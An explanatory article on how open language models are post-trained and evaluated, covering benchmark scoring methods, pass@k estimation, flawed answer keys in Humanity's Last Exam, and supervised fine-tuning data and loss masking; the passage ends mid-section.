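# How open-model developers evaluate and post-train language models

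## Open models, post-training and the development loop

An open language model is one whose parameters, the numbers that determine its output for a given input, are available for anyone to download and run. Developers build such a model in two phases. They first train a network to continue text, using trillions of words. Further training, called post-training, then teaches it to follow instructions, reason through problems or operate software. Developers use test scores to guide both phases. The quickest way to find out whether a change to the training data helped is usually to run a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers also publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and people read them before choosing one. Much of the public discussion of open models is about what these scores do and do not show.

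### From continuing text to answering

Networks compute with numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens and gives each one a number. A token can be a single character, a fragment or a whole word. The evaluation guide by Open Evals, a team at the AI company Hugging Face, gives the example of *similar*, *similarity* and *dissimilar*, which all share the token *similar* if *dis* and *ity* are separate tokens. Given some text, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks a likely candidate, often with a little randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a stop marker or the output reaches a length limit.

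A model completing the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was" might give "George" a probability of 0.8, then "W." 0.9 after "George", then "Bush" 0.99 after "George W." (these numbers are invented). The chance of getting all three in a row is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.99, or about 71%. In the other 29% of runs, the model generates different text, which is one reason the same model can get different scores on the same test.

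During training, a program takes a passage, checks what probability the model gave to the token that came next, and adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more probable. According to *Lecture 1*, on the website of a textbook about post-training, developers often do this over 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, and they gather 10 to 20 times as much data as they end up using. The result is a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token.

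The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the sentence about 2006 to two models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continues it with "George W. Bush, the governor of Florida in 2006 was Jeb Bush" and carries on to John McCain. Tülu 3 405B, which the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) made by post-training that model, treats the words as a question and answers it. Both models produce the right name, but the base model's output runs on like the longer lists of facts in which sentences that open this way often appear.

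The two phases are less distinct than they used to be. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the technical report on Ai2's main model family, describes how the developers deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into the last portions of the base model's training text. The base model still learns only by predicting the next token, but some of the text it predicts already looks like a conversation with an assistant.

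Training takes weeks, and at intervals developers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints. The finished base model and the model released to the public are both checkpoints.

Developers use three kinds of signal in post-training to show a model what good behaviour looks like. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce good answers written by people or other models. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one marked. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own answers and a program checks them, for instance by running the code or comparing the final number with the known result. Ettinger and colleagues used all three, in that order, to train the reasoning version of Olmo 3, and saw gains at each stage.

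### Open-weight and fully open models

An open-weight model has weights, or parameters, that anyone can download and run. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. Closed models such as Claude and GPT, which lead on most tests, come with none of these, and customers can use them only through an online service.

The everyday vocabulary for open models is inconsistent. In People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), as is common in the press, "open source" AI mainly means that the weights are available. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, reserves "open source" for models released with their weights, data and code. Amazon (2026) introduced its Ergo model on December 1 as "fully open-weights", which sounds like "fully open" but means much less. Amazon offers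 customers the ability to run Ergo on their own hardware and customize it with their own data, and the weights are enough for that.

Most of the prominent open models in late 2026 are open-weight only. Chinese companies form the largest group of developers: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi), Zhipu (GLM), Alibaba (Qwen) and the electronics maker Xiaomi (MiMo). Developers outside China include Mistral in Paris (Large 4) and, in the United States, Amazon, Meta and the startup Reflection (Beam).

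Open-model developers differ in what they publish besides the weights. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3 with a technical report and key parts of the infrastructure that trained it, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Xiaomi went further in one respect. Brand and Lambert (2026) point out in *Latest open artifacts (#25)* that it published some of the environments (tasks with automatic scoring) it used for reinforcement learning, which is rare for a model of that size. A good technical report can tell outsiders a lot about method, but they still can't repeat the training without the data.

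A model that anyone can download may still have a licence that restricts its use. DeepSeek uses the MIT licence, which allows nearly every use, including resale. Lambert's lecture lists Kimi K3's own licence among those that require a separate agreement above a revenue threshold, which is $20 million for companies that sell access to the model.

Fewer developers are fully open. They include Ai2, which makes Olmo, Hugging Face, which makes SmolLM, and Marin, a project with roots at Stanford. The Swiss model Apertus and the older Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, are also fully open. The Olmo 3 release shows how much a fully open release can contain. It includes the text that the base model trained on, up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and the larger pool of 9 trillion from which Ai2 drew it. It also includes separate datasets for each stage of post-training, the programs for cleaning data,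 training and evaluation, the training logs, and checkpoints saved during training. Ai2 calls this whole chain the "model flow" in its launch post, *Olmo 3*.

NVIDIA sits in between. It publishes most of the data behind its Nemotron models, but not all of it.

Kimi K3, an open-weight model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost 90 times as many as the largest Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion. Most people would therefore not choose to use the models that outsiders can study most thoroughly, and a finding about Olmo may not carry over to Kimi.

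### The development loop

The daily work of making a model is a loop. A developer chooses data and a training method, trains the model, runs benchmarks, and compares the scores with the previous checkpoint's. If the new checkpoint is better, it becomes the starting point for the next round; otherwise the developer discards it and tries something else. An ablation is a more controlled version of this comparison, in which the developer trains one model with a change and compares it with a baseline that lacks it.

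Full-size training runs are too expensive for most of these experiments, so developers run the loop on small models and hope the lessons transfer to larger ones. Ettinger and colleagues developed their recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, then quickly applied it to the 32-billion-parameter model. They used models of 1 billion parameters or fewer to make decisions about the base model's data.

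Many benchmarks are uninformative at that size. A very small model may get about 25% on four-option questions whatever data it trained on, because it is guessing, so the score doesn't reflect a data change that would help a large model. The team instead measured how much probability the small models gave to the text of the correct answer, which can improve long before a model starts to get answers right. They also averaged over groups of related benchmarks to avoid reading too much into a small change on one. To form the groups, they collected 23,000 scores from 70 existing models and put together the benchmarks that ranked those models similarly, with some adjustments by hand.

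Ettinger and colleagues give enough detail to estimate the cost of one turn of the post-training loop. In the supervised fine-tuning stage of the 32-billion-parameter model, they had to choose a learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. They tried four values in parallel, each on 256 graphics processors (GPUs) for 36 hours. That makes 4 × 256 × 36 = 36,864 GPU-hours, or roughly $74,000 at the team's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. Evaluating the results, merging checkpoints and confirming the choice took another 12 hours, bringing the stage to two days. The team says it has to test several settings because the theory of post-training, and of reinforcement learning in particular, isn't developed enough to predict good ones.

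Developers sometimes continue a training run after releasing a model. After releasing Olmo 3 in November 2025, Ai2 resumed its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, about 113,000 GPU-hours, and released the resulting checkpoint in December as Olmo 3.1 Think. Ai2 reports gains of more than 5 points on AIME (a mathematics competition), more than 4 on IFEval and more than 20 on IFBench. IFEval and IFBench both test whether a model follows precise instructions, but the IFEval score probably rose less partly because it had less room to improve. The new checkpoint scores 93.8 on IFEval, close to the ceiling, and 68.1 on IFBench. The extra training would have seemed much less worthwhile to someone who looked only at IFEval.

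An outsider with only the weights can rerun the benchmarks. They can also take measurements that require the probabilities a model assigns to text, which most closed services don't return, according to Open Evals.

Outsiders can check a developer's comparison with the previous checkpoint only if that checkpoint is also released. Alibaba released Qwen 3 32B, one of Olmo 3's main rivals, without its base model, so nobody outside the company can measure what post-training added to it. Olmo 3's release includes the base model and the checkpoints from later stages, which makes this measurement possible.

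Outsiders can inspect the choice of data only in fully open models, and this is the choice that matters most for research. Ettinger and colleagues point out that the leading open work on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards starts from models with undisclosed training data. If that data included the test questions, a training method could look effective when it isn't. They cite experiments in which rewards unrelated to whether the answer was right raised scores about as much as correct rewards did. To give researchers a cleaner starting point, they released a version of Olmo 3 trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, on problems they had screened for overlap with the earlier training text.

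On November 30, 2026, Ai2 released Olmicro, five models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters that share one recipe, with checkpoints from throughout training. Outsiders can even rerun part of the development loop by starting from one of those checkpoints and changing the recipe to see what happens. Ai2 also included some shorter experiments with the models' architecture, which is welcome because outsiders can't learn about abandoned experiments from final weights alone.

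Ai2 credits its open releases with helping independent researchers find unintended behaviours, gaps in medical knowledge, the origins of some reasoning abilities and reuse of human-written text. Ai2 is not a neutral judge of the value of openness, but researchers do need access to the training data to trace an ability to its origins in training or a phrase to the book it came from.

### Three uses of evaluation

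People run benchmarks for three different purposes, and a good test for one can be a poor test for another.

During development, developers use evaluations to guide training decisions, so they care about the difference in score between two runs rather than the absolute scores. The test has to take little compute, because they will run it hundreds of times, and be sensitive enough to detect small improvements. For example, the probability measure that the Olmo team used on small models helps developers choose between two datasets, though it would be meaningless for advertising a model.

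The second purpose is to report a release. Here the level of the score does matter, because readers will compare it with other developers' numbers. But developers often report the same benchmarks they used in the development loop. Open Evals warns that this biases the result, because someone who has spent months keeping whatever raised a score has tuned the model towards that test. To avoid this, Ettinger and colleagues set aside four benchmarks and did not run them on the Olmo 3 base models until after the release.

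Amazon's announcement of Ergo shows the limits of even a careful report. On DeepSWE, a public benchmark of software engineering, Ergo solves 74.2% of the tasks and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro solves 77.9%. On AI SWE, a set of tasks from Amazon's own businesses, Ergo leads with 65.4% to Kimi's 58.6%. Amazon considers its internal tasks the more objective measure because it kept their data out of training, which is a real advantage over a public test. But Moonshot can't check these tasks, and they may well resemble the problems that Amazon's engineers had in mind while they built the model.

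The third purpose is choosing a model for a particular job, for which an overall winner is little use. Someone who wants help with scientific computing would look at Terminal-Bench Science in the same announcement, where Kimi solves 35.7% of the tasks and Ergo 21.3%. Someone with thousands of routine programming jobs might care more that Ergo averages 14.3 minutes and $1.41 per task on AI SWE, against 21.7 minutes and $1.58 for Kimi. Open Evals advises users to try the top few models from a relevant leaderboard on their actual work, and to write their own test if no existing one resembles that work. With open weights, they can do this on their own machines, using data they would not want to send to anyone else.

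## How a benchmark score is produced

To produce a benchmark score, software puts each task into a prompt, runs the model with particular sampling settings, finds the answer in the output and applies a scoring rule. Changing any of these steps can change the score, even if the model stays the same.

Meta's Llama 3 8B has two published scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of 1,172 grade-school science questions. It scored 60.2% on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard and 78.6% in Meta's documentation, both with 25 solved examples in the prompt. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) attributes the gap to how the two organisations posed the questions. This choice also affects comparisons between models. Llama 3 8B led the older Llama 2 13B by less than a point on the leaderboard but by 11 points in Meta's figures.

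The weights were identical, so the 18-point gap between the two scores can't reflect a difference in scientific knowledge. A score is only indirect evidence of the ability people usually want to know about, such as understanding science. Open Evals suggests that developers whose model tops a benchmark should claim only that it is the best on these samples, for a task they hope is a good proxy for the ability.

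### Scoring by probability

One question in ARC-Easy, the easier companion set, is about what Earth's core is mostly made of. The options are basalt, iron, magma and quartz, and the right answer is iron.

In log-likelihood scoring, the software attaches each option to the question in turn and records the probability the model gives to each of the option's tokens, without having the model write anything. The software could multiply these probabilities, but in practice it adds their logarithms, which ranks the options in the same order. The option with the highest total counts as the model's answer.

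A question with fixed answer options can be scored in two formats. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists the options with letters, and the software compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D". In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the software compares the probabilities of the answers themselves, such as "basalt", "iron", "magma" and "quartz".

In the cloze format, each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by another number below 1, so long answers tend to lose to short ones. The usual remedy is to divide the log-probability by the number of tokens or characters in the answer, which can change which option wins. Suppose a model gives the correct answer, "iron", a probability of 0.30 and "magma" 0.25, with the other two options far behind (these numbers are invented). Without normalization, iron wins. "Iron" has five characters and "magma"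 six, counting the space before each word, so the normalized scores are ln(0.30)/5 = −0.241 and ln(0.25)/6 = −0.231. Magma now has the higher score, so the model gets the question wrong.

Gu and colleagues found such an accident on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where some models scored slightly better with character normalization because "yes" is one character longer than "no". They still recommend character normalization for ARC-Easy and several other benchmarks, where it gave the best or nearly the best scores across the 15 models they tested. For benchmarks with unusual wording in the options, they instead divide each answer's probability by its probability without the question. "Whirlpool bath" is an unlikely phrase in any context, and this correction keeps it from losing to "bathtub" for that reason alone.

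Small base models do better in the cloze format because it resembles ordinary text. Picking a letter from a list is a separate skill that models learn late. Gu and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model throughout its training on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Its multiple-choice score stayed at chance until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, while its cloze score was informative well before that. On ARC-Challenge, the weakest 8 of the 15 models scored close to chance in the multiple-choice format but above chance in the cloze format.

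The cloze format, which leaves the answer options out of the prompt, gives misleading scores for strong models. Llama 3 70B scores 93.7% on ARC-Challenge when it picks from lettered options and 69.0% in the cloze format, where it makes about five times as many errors. Without seeing the options, a strong model may put most of its probability on a good answer that isn't among them, and an option such as "none of the above" makes no sense.

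Log-likelihood scoring is fast and involves no random sampling, but it only ranks the given options. In the invented example, iron and magma together have a probability of 0.55, so the model might well have written something else if its output had not been restricted to those options. Open Evals notes that this restriction slightly inflates the scores of small models.

### From solved examples to written reasoning

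The alternative is generative scoring, in which the model writes an answer and the software marks it. This is closer to how people use models, but the scores depend much more on the prompt. Lambert writes in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* that generative scoring has been standard for post-trained models since about 2024.

A base model given only an exam question may continue with another exam question. Developers therefore used few-shot prompts, which start with several solved questions in the same layout. After five questions that each end with "Answer:" and a letter, the model is far more likely to follow the next "Answer:" with a letter than with anything else. Developers usually used five examples for MMLU and eight for GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

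Researchers then found that mathematics scores rose if the solved examples included the working. An example about tennis balls would show that two cans of three balls make six, and that five plus six is eleven, before stating "The answer is 11". The model then wrote out its own steps, predicting each one from text that included the previous steps. Soon, adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt was enough to make the model write out its working.

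Post-training made the solved examples unnecessary, since a model that has learned to follow instructions can answer a question without them. Researchers call a prompt with no solved examples a zero-shot prompt. Ai2 still used a mixture of prompts with and without examples for Tülu 3 in the summer of 2024, but zero-shot prompts were the norm by early 2025. In its MMLU prompt for Tülu 3, Ai2 asked for concise reasoning and a last sentence of the form "Therefore, the answer is (ANSWER_LETTER)". It included the instruction about the last sentence twice, presumably to make models more likely to follow it.

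Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also need suitable sampling settings. The main one is temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, then rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At 0, the software always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

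Open Evals recommends greedy decoding for comparing checkpoints during training, but it works badly for models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning. Once a model has repeated a sentence, it becomes more likely to repeat it again, and with greedy decoding it may continue until it reaches the length limit. A little randomness helps the model break out of the loop, but it also makes the score vary from run to run. Lambert quotes the warning in Alibaba's documentation for its Qwen models, "DO NOT use greedy decoding", and describes a developer's recommended settings as "free" performance.

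The length limit also affects the score. If the software cuts a model off before it finishes reasoning, there is no answer to mark, even if the reasoning was correct up to that point.

### Finding and marking the answer

A model might answer the question about Earth's core with "B", "(B)", "iron", or three paragraphs of explanation that end in "so the answer is B". The software has to extract an answer from this text and compare it with the answer key.

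The name of a scoring rule can be misleading. Open Evals found tasks labelled "exact match" whose code compared the answer key with only the beginning or only the end of the output. If the key is "B", a rule that looks only at the beginning would accept "Basalt".

Scoring software also rejects some correct answers. Open Evals tried a simple extraction method on MATH, a set of competition problems. The method extracted nothing from "100%" or from an answer written as an interval, and it treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different numbers. Math-Verify, a parser built for the purpose, handled all of these. Llama 3.1 models solved problems from the harder part of MATH but scored poorly on the Open LLM Leaderboard because they used GSM8K's answer format, even though the prompt included examples of the right one.

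Marking a correct answer wrong because it ignores the requested format may be fair. Ignoring the format is a fault, and a serious one if another program has to read the output. But it is a fault in following instructions, and most people who see a low score on MATH will conclude that the model is bad at mathematics. It makes more sense to test the two skills separately, with a benchmark such as IFEval for instruction following and a parser that accepts varied formats for mathematics. Some developers use a judge model, a language model that grades answers, to recognise the same answer in different forms.

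Even the layout of a question affects the score. Open Evals found that a model's score on parts of MMLU changed by up to 7 points between prompts with the same meaning that differed in details such as "A" or "A." before an option.

### Several answers to one question

When a model's answers vary between attempts, a developer can sample several per question. The score's meaning depends on how the developer combines them.

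Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Open Evals instead describes it as at least k passes, which would be a much stricter test. The standard way to estimate pass@k comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues' 2021 paper on OpenAI's early programming model Codex, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 programming problems, and a program counts as correct if it passes a set of automatic tests. They preferred tests to comparison with a reference solution because two correct programs can look completely different.

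The obvious way to measure pass@k is to generate k answers to each problem and see whether any is right. This is noisy, since each problem comes out as either 0 or 1. Chen and colleagues instead generate a larger number of answers, n, and count the correct ones, c. They then work out how often a random selection of k answers from the n would include a correct one. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things out of n. A selection with no correct answer has to come entirely from the n − c wrong ones, and there are C(n − c, k) of those. The estimate for one problem is therefore

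pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and the benchmark score is the average over all problems. With 10 answers, 3 of them correct, and k = 5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 possible selections, of which C(7, 5) = 21 contain only wrong answers. The estimate is 1 − 21/252, or 0.917.

This estimator is unbiased, meaning that it averages out to the true value over many repetitions. If the model's true success rate is p, any k of the n answers are independent attempts, and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The formula averages over every possible selection of k answers, which leaves the expected value unchanged.

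A shortcut for estimating pass@5 is to treat the five attempts as draws with replacement from the answers already sampled, so the same wrong answer can come up several times. If three of ten answers are correct, each draw fails with probability 0.7, and all five fail with probability 0.7^5 ≈ 0.168. The estimated pass@5 is then 1 − 0.168 = 0.832.

The shortcut underestimates the score on average, even though it gives the correct value, 0.832, when a model with a true success rate of 0.3 gets exactly three out of ten answers right. Sometimes the model will get only one or none right, and the shortcut's estimate then falls by more than it rises when the model does better than expected. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the shortcut gives this model 0.760, while the unbiased formula gives the correct 0.832. Chen and colleagues found that the shortfall shrinks as n grows but persists even when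 n is more than five times k. A developer who uses the shortcut can therefore report a higher score for the same model by sampling more answers.

*CodeForge-MA* (2026), a paper on code generation, points out that at k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, the share of correct answers. Avg@k measures the same quantity by averaging accuracy over k answers to each question. The k in avg@k is easy to confuse with the k in pass@k. Raising k from 4 to 32 makes avg@k a more precise estimate of the same quantity, but it makes pass@k much easier to pass.

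Majority voting takes the most common answer and marks only that one. Its result depends on how the wrong answers are distributed, which makes no difference to the other two measures. Suppose again that three of ten answers are correct:

| Measure | All seven wrong answers differ | Four wrong answers agree |
|---|---|---|
| pass@5 | 0.917 | 0.917 |
| avg@10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Majority vote | correct | wrong |

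Avg@k is the relevant score for someone who will ask a model once and use the answer. Majority voting suits problems where there is time for several attempts but no way to check them, as long as the answers are short enough to compare. Pass@k is relevant when something can identify the correct attempt, such as a test suite or a proof checker. Without one, it can greatly overstate how well the model will perform in use. A version of Codex solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one attempt and 77.5% with 100 attempts when the tests were used to select the correct one. When Chen and colleagues instead selected the attempt with the highest average log-probability per token, the model solved 44.5%.

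The best temperature also depends on k. For one of the smaller Codex models, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because extra attempts help only if they differ. A pass@1 score calculated from answers sampled at the best temperature for pass@100 may be lower than the model could achieve.

### Wrong answer keys and saturation

All of this assumes that the answer key is right. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of 2,500 expert-written questions to test the strongest models. One question asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer is oganesson, an element that physicists first made that year.

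Lambert counts three mistakes in this answer. Oganesson is probably not a gas, probably not noble (unreactive), and not terrestrial, since only about five atoms have ever existed, all of them synthetic. *Oganesson* (2020), a computational chemistry paper, puts the melting point at about 325 kelvin, or 52 °C, so the element would be solid at room temperature. The answer key is defensible only if "noble gas" means any element in that column of the periodic table. A model that answers radon, the rarest noble gas found in nature, gets no credit.

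Other answer keys are less clearly wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a question about metal fatigue whose answer depends on a maximum number of loading cycles. The key uses 10 million, but 1 million is equally standard. The researchers closely reviewed 99 physics questions from the exam and found that 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible.

The problem may be worse in chemistry and biology. The research company FutureHouse checked 321 questions with its own literature-search agent and outside experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about half, with the rest open to interpretation. The exam's organisers ran their own check and arrived at 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. So part of the disagreement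 is about how much dissent makes an answer wrong, but even 18% is high for an answer key.

One cause of wrong answer keys is hasty review. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify the answer in full. Another cause is that the organisers accepted only questions that leading models had failed, which raises the share with wrong keys. For example, if 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys and models solve 80% of the other 950, the models are marked wrong on all 50 faulty questions and 190 sound ones. Of the 240 accepted questions, 21% have wrong keys, compared with 5% of those submitted.

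A simple way to find such errors is to check the questions that nearly every model gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes such a check on the multiple-choice questions of three statistics exams, which found two wrong answer keys, both in the same high-school exam. The method can't find questions where the models give the same wrong answer as the key, so its corrections tend to raise scores.

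In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed every question in Humanity's Last Exam. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the corrected exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose original wording or answer was wrong. Some of the gain may come from clearer questions being easier. The team also used models to help find and repair errors, which could favour answers that models tend to give, although human experts made the final decisions.

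Wrong answer keys also help explain why scores often level off below 100%. If 5% of a benchmark's keys are wrong, a perfect model would score 95%. A model that answers 98% of the questions correctly would score about 93.1%, and one that answers 99% correctly would score about 94.1%. The second model makes half as many mistakes, but its score is only about a point higher, and more than four fifths of its answers that are marked wrong are correct. A score well above 95% would be suspicious, because the model would have to reproduce errors in the key.

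A benchmark is saturated when scores are too close to its ceiling to separate models. Lambert puts the usual ceiling at 90 to 95%. Ambiguous questions, failures to extract a model's answer, and unanswerable questions all lower the ceiling. Some MMLU questions, for example, refer to missing diagrams. In response, researchers have made MMLU-Redux, a cleaned version of MMLU, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version with more answer options.

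### Evaluation software

Few developers write the whole procedure from scratch. The main open programs are lm-evaluation-harness from EleutherAI, LightEval from Hugging Face, OLMES from Ai2 and Inspect from the UK AI Security Institute. They supply the prompts, run the model, extract the answers and calculate the scores. (The "harness" in the first name has nothing to do with an agent harness, the tools and control loop through which a model acts on a task.)

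Two scores from the same program may not be comparable, because most of these programs offer several ways to run the same benchmark. OLMES began as an attempt to standardize those choices for ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Gu and colleagues fixed the wording of each prompt and chose five solved examples by hand, avoiding sets in which nearly all the right answers were "A". They also specified a space before each option's letter, because many tokenizers treat "A" after a space and "A" at the start of a line as different tokens. OLMES tests each model in both the multiple-choice and the cloze format and keeps the better score. This slightly favors models that do about equally well in both, but it allows a fair comparison between a small model that can't yet answer with a letter and a large one that can.

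A standard like this lets outsiders repeat a measurement and compare their own model's score with the result. It doesn't change the questions or the answer key, so every program that uses the original Humanity's Last Exam will mark radon wrong. Repeated scores may also differ slightly, because different graphics processors, or different numbers of questions processed at once, cause tiny differences in rounding. When two options are almost equally likely, those differences can change the answer.

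## Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers, token by token. It is usually the first stage of post-training because later methods work better on a model that already answers in a predictable format. Developers can skip SFT, as DeepSeek did when it trained its experimental R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from a base model (Lambert, 2026, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*). DeepSeek's full R1 model did go through SFT.

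### Which tokens count

An SFT dataset consists of prompts, x, each with an example answer, y. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives the usual loss, the number that training tries to reduce:

L = −Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

The sum runs over all the examples. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so each token adds its own negative log-probability to the loss. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds −ln 0.5 = 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.05 adds 3.00. Training software usually divides the total by the number of tokens. As in base-model training, the model only predicts the next token of existing text and doesn't write anything itself.

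Many examples contain text that the model shouldn't learn to write, such as the user's messages. A mask removes those tokens from the loss, although the model still reads them as context. Suppose a user asks for 17 × 23, the model calls a calculator, the calculator returns 391, and the model answers "It is 391" and stops. The probabilities here are invented, and the division into tokens is simplified:

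| Part of the example | Token probabilities | Negative log-probability | In the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's question | any | any | no |
| Call to the calculator | 0.4, 0.9, 0.9 | 1.13 | yes |
| Calculator's result | 0.05 | 3.00 | no |
| Answer and stop marker | 0.5, 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 | 1.07 | yes |

The loss is (1.13 + 1.07) / 7, or 0.31 per token. If the developer forgot to mask the calculator's result, that one token would add more to the total loss than the other seven combined, and training would push the model to produce 391 itself. After many such examples, the model might invent tool results instead of waiting for real ones. If the developer masked the stop marker by mistake, the model would never learn to end its answer and might continue until it reached the length limit.

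### Chat templates

A model reads a conversation as a single sequence of tokens, and a chat template defines the format of that sequence. The template puts markers around each message to show where it starts and ends and whether it comes from the user, the model or a tool. It also specifies how the model separates its reasoning from its answer.

Templates differ between developers. In *From Base to Reasoning Model*, an account of post-training a small Llama model, Siri adopted the common ChatML template by assigning its markers to unused special tokens in Llama's vocabulary. For Olmo 3 Instruct, the version of Olmo that answers without long reasoning, Ettinger and colleagues added new tokens to the vocabulary to mark tool calls. They found that using one format across all their tool data was crucial for stable behaviour.

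Template errors are easy to miss because training runs normally and the loss still falls. If the template used after training differs from the one used during it, the model receives markers it hasn't learned, and its scores can drop for reasons unrelated to skill. Ettinger and colleagues cite experiments in which fixing the prompt template helped more than reinforcement learning did.

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon guarded against such errors while post-training GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open-weight base model with 106 billion parameters. The team converted 17 datasets to one format, repaired broken reasoning tags and discarded examples with no answer to learn from. Programs then checked that the tags were paired, that speakers took turns in a valid order, and that the mask was consistent around tool calls. The team also split long conversations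 into one example per completed response, removing the reasoning from earlier answers.

### Continued pretraining and distillation

Continued pretraining uses the same loss as SFT, but applies it to every token in documents and usually involves far more text. The distinction is less clear in mid-training, the late stage of base-model training, which in Olmo 3 included instructions and worked reasoning. Siri's mid-training used four passes over about 35 billion tokens, and the SFT that followed used about four passes over 2.5 billion.

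Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs or token probabilities of another, the teacher. SFT on another model's answers is one form of distillation, and it uses the same loss as SFT on answers written by people. A student can also learn to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry more information than the one token the teacher picked. In on-policy distillation, the teacher supplies those probabilities for text that the student wrote.

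### Who writes the answers

OpenAI fine-tuned InstructGPT in 2022 on demonstrations written by people, but today's open SFT data comes largely from other models. Chang and colleagues took every prompt and answer for Rufus-Air from public datasets. They name models that generated material in 12 of the 17 datasets, most often DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Qwen3, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. For the other five, they list only where the problems or conversations came from, though one has "Distilled" in its name, which suggests that it also contains model-generated material.

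The whole collection has 9.01 million examples and 44.5 billion tokens, of which 27.0 billion remain in the loss after masking. Its make-up looks quite different depending on whether one counts examples or tokens:

| Category | Share of examples | Share of training tokens | Training tokens per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| General agent tasks | 39.6% | 14.2% | 1,100 |
| General chat | 17.7% | 12.2% | 2,100 |
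| Science and engineering | 15.1% | 8.8% | 1,700 |
| Mathematics | 12.7% | 29.4% | 6,900 |
| Code | 8.8% | 15.7% | 5,400 |
| Coding agents | 6.1% | 19.7% | 9,700 |

Mathematics and coding-agent data make up 18.8% of the examples but 49.1% of the training tokens, because worked solutions and programming sessions are long. Token share is a better measure than example count of what the model is mostly trained on.

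Dolci Think SFT, the dataset for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3, has 2.25 million examples, about a quarter as many. About 42% are mathematics and science, 30% code, and 19% chat and precise instructions. It has no agent category because Ai2 put its tool-use examples into the data for Olmo 3 Instruct. The examples are less varied than their number suggests, because about 753,000 of the mathematics examples come from a collection that repeats each problem 16 times with different worked answers, which leaves about 47,000 distinct problems.

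Ettinger and colleagues generated many of the answers with other models, using QwQ-32B for code and precise instructions and DeepSeek R1 for chat and safety. For one large set of programming problems, they kept only answers that passed tests written by GPT-4.1. For tool use, they collected about 29,000 sessions in which GPT models used real tools, and 200,000 in which GPT models generated everything, including the user's requests and the tools' outputs. The simulated sessions cover far more kinds of tools, but the real ones more often require several steps.

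Answers generated by other models carry those models' habits, so Ettinger and colleagues removed answers that mentioned other developers, contained too many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values. They also added 290 prompts about Olmo's own identity. Public data can also have licence restrictions. One of Rufus-Air's sources prohibits commercial use, so a company can't assume that it may copy the recipe. Developers also have to screen such data for benchmark questions, and Chang and colleagues removed 4,187 examples for this reason.

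SFT was the largest use of compute that the Rufus-Air team could account for. Three passes through the data took about 13 days on 512 GPUs, or 160,000 GPU-hours. The loss per token fell from 0.84 to 0.42 in the first pass, then to 0.38 in the second and 0.34 in the third, but benchmark scores levelled off during the first pass. Most of the later drop in loss probably came from the model getting better at predicting answers it had already seen. The team continued from a checkpoint in the second pass rather than the last one.

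### Format or ability

Researchers disagree about whether SFT adds ability or only draws out what the base model can already do. Zhou and colleagues proposed the second view, called the superficial alignment hypothesis, in 2023, after they turned a base model into a good assistant by fine-tuning it on 1,000 carefully chosen examples.

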